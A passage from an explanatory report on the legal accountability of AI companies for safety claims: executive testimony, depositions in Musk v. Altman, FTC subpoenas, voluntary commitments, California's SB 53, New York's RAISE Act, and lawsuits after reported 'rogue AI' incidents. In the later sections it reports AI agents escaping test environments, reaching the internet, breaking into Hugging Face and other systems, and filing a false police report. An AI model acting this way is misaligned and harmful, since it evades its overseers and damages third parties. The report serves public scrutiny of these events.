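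None of those remarks was under oath or addressed to Congress, so none could be perjury, although Nvidia's shareholders might try to use them under Rule 10b-5. On December 3, Huang swore that the remarks had been honest: "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He said that, based on Nvidia's investigations at the time, he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. To convict him, prosecutors would need evidence that he had believed otherwise, such as an internal report he had read before speaking to the press. The tobacco executives' answers raised the same difficulty.

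Nvidia's license applications may be a more promising subject. Warren asked whether the company had told the Commerce Department that China's military had no reason to rely on diverted chips. Huang replied that it had called such reliance "unlikely." If Nvidia had contrary information when it applied, a false statement to the department could be a crime under Section 1001, even without testimony to Congress. But it would be hard to prove the statement false because "unlikely" is a judgment.

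After the hearing, Warren said that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress," which she called a felony, and that she would "start the process" of a referral with the committee's other members. *Nvidia Treated Commerce Department As In House Division* (Shalev, 2026) quotes both remarks from The Hill's report. *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate* (Parks, 2026) reports that Banks also pointed to inconsistencies in Huang's testimony. Support from a Republican makes the accusation harder to dismiss as partisan, but it does not amount to a committee majority. Warren is expected to become chair in January, when a referral will be easier.

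Any case against Huang would go to Trump's Justice Department. An official there told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after it briefly removed him in November. During the hearing, Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise." PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Trump wanted Huang to be left to carry on if the investigation found nothing important. TechCrunch reported that the department had repeatedly denied investigating Nvidia at all.

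Prosecutors have until December 2031 to charge Huang over the hearing, so they could still do so under the next president, who takes office in January 2029. Trump could prevent this by pardoning Huang before then, but a pardon would not stop shareholders from suing.

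## What has testimony in lawsuits and agency investigations brought out?

In a federal civil suit, a lawyer can question an executive in a deposition for up to seven hours, compared with a senator's five minutes at a hearing. The lawyer often has the executive's own emails and notes, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the executive dodges a question, as Samuel Bronston did, the lawyer can ask it again until the answer is clear.

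Witnesses generally have to answer even if their own lawyer objects. A judge can order them to answer, and can fine or jail those who still refuse. The suing party can also make a company send someone to testify for it, and the company must prepare that person with the information reasonably available to it. This rule is useful in cases against AI companies, because one team may know about a safety failure that the executives have never heard of.

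The main exception is confidential legal advice. A company that has its lawyers run the inquiry into an escaped AI agent may be able to keep much of it secret, though not the underlying facts. Judges also often let companies mark documents and transcripts confidential before trial. Most suits settle, so the public never sees much of this evidence.

The threat of a court order can be enough to get a company to testify. In September 2026 the New York City Council subpoenaed Elon Musk and SpaceX's AI unit to testify about AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent people to the hearing on October 5, but SpaceX did not. It agreed to testify on October 16 after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

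### Musk v. Altman

The most revealing case so far is the suit Musk filed against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a moneymaking business. The trial took place in federal court in Oakland over three weeks in April and May 2026.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate over AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The subject kept coming up anyway, partly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted.

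Their best evidence on safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a video deposition played for jurors on May 6, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Murati had checked with the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing," according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

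Murati's account is stronger than most complaints about Altman's honesty because it concerns one specific statement, which she had checked with the person most likely to know. But it is one witness's memory of two conversations, and it does not prove that the model skipped the review. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, and Murati could say only whether she believed he was lying. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to criticize him. But Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* notes that she supported his return in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, so she is hard to dismiss as an old enemy.

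### How Altman answered

Altman testified on May 12. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, first asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes when Molo pressed him, according to Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that when asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had occasionally lied. He agreed that people had called him deceptive. He is not known to have answered Murati's specific account of what he said about the lawyers.

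Witnesses can offer only opinions when asked about someone's character. A question such as "What did Jason Kwon tell you about this model, and when?" would be much riskier for a witness to answer, because Kwon and the company's messages could contradict the answer.

Molo got further when he asked about money. Altman confirmed under oath that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by saying he had no equity, an answer Senator Kennedy did not follow up on at the time. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers later objected to Molo's accusations in a court filing. Altman's admission does not make his Senate answer a crime.

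### Other testimony on safety

Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that dismissed Altman, said in her deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her testimony helps explain the dismissal but does not show that any particular safety claim was false. McCauley lost her own seat when Altman returned, so she too may have had a grievance.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India through the Bing search engine, according to NeuronFeed. Kokotajlo had already made the episode public. Campbell also testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization." Her team, which worked on preparing for much more capable AI, no longer existed when she left in 2024.

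Campbell's cross-examination shows why a witness's first answers can give a one-sided picture. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion," the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. A committee whose members all wanted to criticize OpenAI might never have asked her to compare the two.

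### A verdict that settled none of it

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

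Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. They made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, and the form did not ask whether Altman had lied to Murati. Neither her testimony nor OpenAI's victory is a legal finding on whether Altman misled her, though a later court could consider the testimony as evidence.

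The suit still produced far more sworn evidence about OpenAI's internal safety reviews than any congressional hearing has. OpenAI tried twice to end the case before trial by arguing that Musk had sued too late, but the judge ruled both times that the dates were a factual dispute for the jury. If she had accepted the argument at the start, Murati and Campbell might never have testified. Musk could also afford to fight for years and had a commercial reason to do so, because xAI competes with OpenAI. An ordinary user or small shareholder would struggle to pay for a lawsuit that produced the same evidence.

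### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can demand testimony without first suing. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC."

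The subpoenas, formally called civil investigative demands, went out on October 14 and run to more than 50 pages each. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials may matter most for safety claims, because FTC staff can compare what a company told customers with its own incident records, which investors usually cannot do at so early a stage.

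On October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

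FTC witnesses testify under oath, usually in private, with a lawyer beside them and a reporter making a transcript. A company must swear to its written answers and certify under oath that it has handed over the documents the FTC demanded. The company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Most of the evidence the FTC gathers stays confidential unless it brings a case. The public can't obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, but the FTC can give it to Congress, or to other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential. An FTC transcript could help the SEC with its hardest problem, proving what an executive knew when the company made a safety claim. Shareholders can't get this evidence from the FTC, though they may eventually get the same company documents in their own suit.

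The investigation could end without charges, in a settlement, or in a suit for unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine a company for violating an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 FTC privacy order. An FTC settlement can also impose requirements on the technology itself, which securities penalties normally do not. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app that had allegedly deceived users about facial recognition, agreed to delete the models it had developed with their photos.

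Politics could weaken or distort the investigation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal group on AI. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. As of late October, Anthropic was the only company the FTC had named as receiving demands for testimony. This may reflect unfair treatment, or the FTC may simply have started with one company.

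### What executives certify every quarter

Executives of listed companies also sign regular statements, and they can go to prison for signing false ones. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief to make two certifications.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | Annual and quarterly reports | Periodic reports that contain financial statements |
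| What the executives state | To their knowledge, the report has no material falsehood or misleading omission, and its financial information is fairly presented; they have also evaluated the company's disclosure procedures | The report complies with the law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances |
| Who enforces it | Mainly the SEC, through civil cases | The Justice Department, through criminal cases |
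| Maximum prison term | None under this section | 10 years for a knowing violation, 20 for a willful one |

Neither certification is made under oath or requires executives to say that a model is safe. Congress wrote Sarbanes-Oxley to address companies' accounts, for which detailed standards and outside auditors already existed. The law created no equivalent standards or auditors for AI. The certifications also don't cover system cards, blog posts or IPO prospectuses.

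Section 302 can still apply to a safety claim if the company includes it in an annual or quarterly report. Suppose a company reports that no agent has escaped from a test environment, and the chief executive knows that one has. If the claim is material, the certification is false. If the engineers never told the chief executive, that part of the certification may be true, but the SEC could question whether the company's disclosure procedures were as effective as the executives said. That would resemble the SEC's case against the title insurer First American.

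Proving what an executive knew is difficult even in an accounting fraud. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face criminal charges under the certification law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

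Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer should sign their first certifications with the company's first annual report. OpenAI's executives will not have to sign any until it becomes a reporting company.

### Should executives swear that a model is safe?

In 2024, early versions of California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the bill's safety requirements. To get an exemption for a model, a developer would have had to explain, also under penalty of perjury, why it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities.

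Opponents, including Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Wiener replied that the penalty applied only to deliberate lies. He was right about perjury law, but an engineer might still hesitate to sign a document that a prosecutor could read differently years later. In August 2024 Wiener replaced the perjury penalty with civil ones. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

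The best argument for a sworn certification is that it would make it harder for executives to remain ignorant. An executive who had to swear that the safety team's test results were complete would have a personal reason to ask the team. Their exchange would leave records that investigators could later compare with the company's public claims. The SEC set a precedent in June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley, when it ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to state under oath whether their recent financial reports were accurate.

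An executive who swore that "this model is safe" would be stating an opinion, so if they sincerely believed it, they would not commit perjury even if the model caused a disaster. A careful lawyer would also qualify the statement so heavily that readers would learn little from it. If the law punished honest errors as well as lies, companies might refuse to release useful models or look for an employee willing to take the risk.

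A narrower certification could avoid much of this. An executive could swear that the company ran a listed set of tests, reported every result to the board and passed on any written recommendation against release, all of which would leave records. New York's financial regulator already requires something similar for cybersecurity, though without an oath. Banks, insurers and other firms it licenses must certify each year that they materially complied with its security rules, or admit that they did not and say when they will. In 2021 a brokerage, National Securities, paid $3 million to settle charges that included certifying compliance without having fully introduced multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The regulator could check that claim because its rules specified the safeguard. A law on AI certifications would need to be equally specific about the tests.

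## Can a voluntary safety commitment be enforced?

No US law yet makes executives swear to the results of their companies' safety tests. Many of frontier AI companies' commitments about dangerous models are voluntary. Breaking one is not illegal in itself, but it can become illegal if the company misled customers or investors about it, wrote it into a contract, or is subject to a statute that makes it binding. California has had such a statute since January 2026.

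### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House, which set no penalties for breaking them. The companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The other four commitments covered letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, labeling AI-generated content, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as disease and climate change. Nine more companies signed up over the next year.

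Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a risk below that level. But each company chose its own levels, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different amounts of risk.

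Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of these policies specify which safeguards a model needs once it has certain capabilities. If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company has to protect the model's weights better and filter its answers more strictly.

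Small differences in wording determine whether a company can break a voluntary safety commitment. In an account of how it was meeting its commitments, Anthropic (2025) wrote that when models reach certain capability thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards." The same document lists nine techniques for assessing risk, from outside evaluations to threat modeling, that the company "may employ." Anthropic would break the first promise if a model reached one of those thresholds and it added no safeguards, but it could skip any of the nine techniques without contradicting the second statement.

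### How well they kept the promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

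A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised security. The company may have had it but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies keep their promises, but they don't prove that any company broke one.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded what 12 AI companies promised in their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or to specify which capabilities would make them pause development. A company could fully comply with such a framework and still take large risks.

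Even a simple case can turn into an argument about definitions. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labeled the first version "experimental," said it was honoring them. The Seoul text gives no one the authority to decide whether an experimental version counts as a release.

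### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's commitment to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic now says it will delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for future safety work, and it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole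 industry should take.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that test results had been ambiguous about whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that it didn't think one company could achieve the strictest security levels alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

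On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who want AI development to speed up. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

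Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the pause commitment. Anyone who trusted Anthropic more because of that commitment, including employees who joined for that reason, learned that it would last only until the company judged the disadvantages too great. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competition. Anthropic still delayed its next training run that autumn, though no policy required it to, which shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But outsiders had no right to insist on the delay and have no right to object if Anthropic ends it early.

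The change would make a poor basis for a fraud case. Anthropic announced it publicly nine months before the IPO, so investors who bought the shares would struggle to claim they had relied on the old version.

### When a broken promise deceives customers

Consumer-protection law is the most direct way to punish a company that falsely says it is keeping a safety promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, that anyone bought shares or that anyone lost money.

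The agency developed this approach in cases about privacy policies, which companies also wrote voluntarily. In 2014, after reports that employees were looking up riders' trips, Uber said that it closely monitored staff access to personal data. In a 2017 case, the FTC alleged that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system less than a year after introducing it. Uber settled and accepted 20 years of outside privacy audits. An AI company that announced round-the-clock monitoring of its agents and then quietly switched it off would risk the same charge.

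The comparison with Uber has a weak point. Uber's riders plainly cared who could see their trips, but a person who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how the developer isolates experimental models that the public can't use. A hospital or bank that buys AI agents probably does care, because it might be relying on the same safeguards.

States have their own versions of this law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and to prove a practice fraudulent, the attorney general needs to show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but judges can count thousands of violations in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000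 violations.

The law can apply to statements outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court considered letters and press releases in which Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected these statements as part of a public debate. The court held that factual claims about Nike's own operations, aimed partly at customers, could count as commercial speech, which the state may ban if it is misleading. The case settled without a trial. An AI company's post about its own test environments looks much like Nike's letters, while an essay about the future of humanity would be better protected.

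In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's deceptive-practices act, in a case mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes the assurances that Florida calls false, including advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections." These assurances concern a product that people use at home, so Florida should have less trouble showing that they mattered to customers.

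### Promises in contracts and to investors

A safety promise can also be made part of a contract. The White House and Seoul commitments probably aren't contracts, because the companies received nothing in exchange and described the promises as voluntary. A large customer could insist on terms such as being told promptly if an agent escapes, and sue if the developer broke them. Ordinary users accept the developer's own terms, which usually disclaim most guarantees.

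Regulators have more bargaining power than users. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation. In return, it agreed that the nonprofit's safety committee could order safeguards, up to halting a model's release, and that the business's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety questions. Those promises began as corporate policy. The two states can now enforce them, although an injured member of the public can't.

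Securities law also covers what a company tells investors about its safety policy. Claiming to have followed the policy is legally riskier than promising to follow it, so a cautious company will tell investors the policy's aims but not whether it met them.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns part of this voluntary system into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers," which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

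Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased weights
- responds to serious incidents
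- manages the danger that a model used internally might get around its overseers

The law lets each company set its own thresholds and decide how strict its safeguards must be. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. But while a framework is in force, failing to follow it is a violation even if the company deceived nobody, which isn't the case under any securities or consumer law.

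SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's frontier models or how the company manages them. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks, either. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

SB 53's exception protects a company only if its statement was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose an executive sincerely announces that no agent has ever escaped from the company's test environment, without having asked the engineers who saw one escape. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail to prove scienter. Under SB 53, the state can still argue that it was unreasonable to make the claim without checking. This makes SB 53 better suited than Rule 10b-5 to safety claims by large companies.

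The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with biological or similar weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover false claims about chatbots' effects on teenagers. It also does not cover investors' losses, because it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

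SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only California's attorney general can sue for it, not shareholders, customers or victims. OpenAI is trying to raise 20,000 times that amount in its current sale of shares. The total could still be large enough to hurt a company if the state counted many false statements as separate violations, and a finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk could be useful evidence for investors. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers.

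### SB 53 in its first year

As of early December 2026, no company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned a coding model that OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehavior that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

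The second complaint came in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control," but had not published them. This complaint is the better test of the law because it is much easier to establish whether a company published a document than whether its safeguards were good enough.

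*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it under SB 53.

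OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The ban on false statements applies whether or not an incident has occurred, so the reporting gap doesn't limit it. If OpenAI misdescribed how it contained models that could carry out major cyberattacks, the state could argue that the company had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk.

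Another limit is that a company can make cautious promises in its legally enforceable document and more impressive ones elsewhere. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This let it remove the pause commitment from the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the framework that California can enforce. A company is still prohibited from lying about its voluntary promises if they concern catastrophic risk.

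SB 53's importance will depend on how California applies it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal bills

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The version legislators passed that June would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. The agreement removed the ban and cut the penalties.

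| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| False statements | Banned | Banned |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
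| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York is also creating an office to oversee AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to certify their cybersecurity. A specialist office could notice a false claim that a busy attorney general would miss. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

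Federal law had not displaced any of these statutes by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them. Congress could override them, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

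A September draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block the release of dangerous models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of November 16, a comprehensive federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

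The House draft's wording would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than it would threaten general consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business, so the state could argue that the law doesn't target AI development. An AI company would reply that the law does target AI development when the state uses it to control how developers test their models.

### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

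On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco, asking the court to freeze development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

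The groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law, but they do not accuse the companies of hiding the danger. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote the companies' own warnings and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and the passage in Anthropic's amended S-1 about harm too great for the insurance industry to cover. Anthropic had warned investors that people might use its statements about AI against it in litigation, and these groups did so 17 days after the prospectus became public.

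Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: building AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the community. None of the five practices is a false statement, so the companies could lose even if all their safety claims were true.

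The suit faces several obstacles. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by showing it diverted staff time to fight the practice, so the groups may qualify. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the incidents at the start of their complaint include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news reports they cite attribute these three to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is less evidence that Google, Meta and SpaceX caused actual harm. A judge may also think that Congress or the state legislature should decide whether to halt a whole industry's research.

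### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. In August, his office had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on September 29 it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

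Unlike the nonprofits, California accuses OpenAI of deception as well as dangerous conduct. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its internal policies and kept testing after evidence showed that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

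| Allegation | Brought by | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its test environments and monitoring | California | False or misleading statements |
| OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards | California | Unsafe conduct |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | California | Unsafe conduct |
| Five companies develop or deploy AI in ways that are unlawful | Nonprofits | Unsafe conduct |
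| The five companies' conduct is a public nuisance | Nonprofits | Unsafe conduct |

Of the five claims, only the deception claim depends on a false statement about safety. Its strength will depend on the exact wording and date of each assurance. A promise of "robust" monitoring is vague enough for OpenAI to call puffery. A statement in June 2026 that experimental models could not reach the internet would be much harder to defend, because an OpenAI team had seen agents reach it in late May. Unlike investors suing under Rule 10b-5, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI's leaders knew what the team had seen.

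OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in that includes technical reports and stronger safeguards. Other companies having the same problem might help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards. It doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a company can still lie about a weakness that its competitors share. The reports OpenAI published after July also don't correct what it told customers before then.

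Bonta based the case on the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and did not list SB 53 among the laws on the complaint's first page. The Unfair Competition Law is easier to use here than SB 53 because it has no good-faith exception and doesn't require the state to show that a misleading statement concerned a risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. California could still argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

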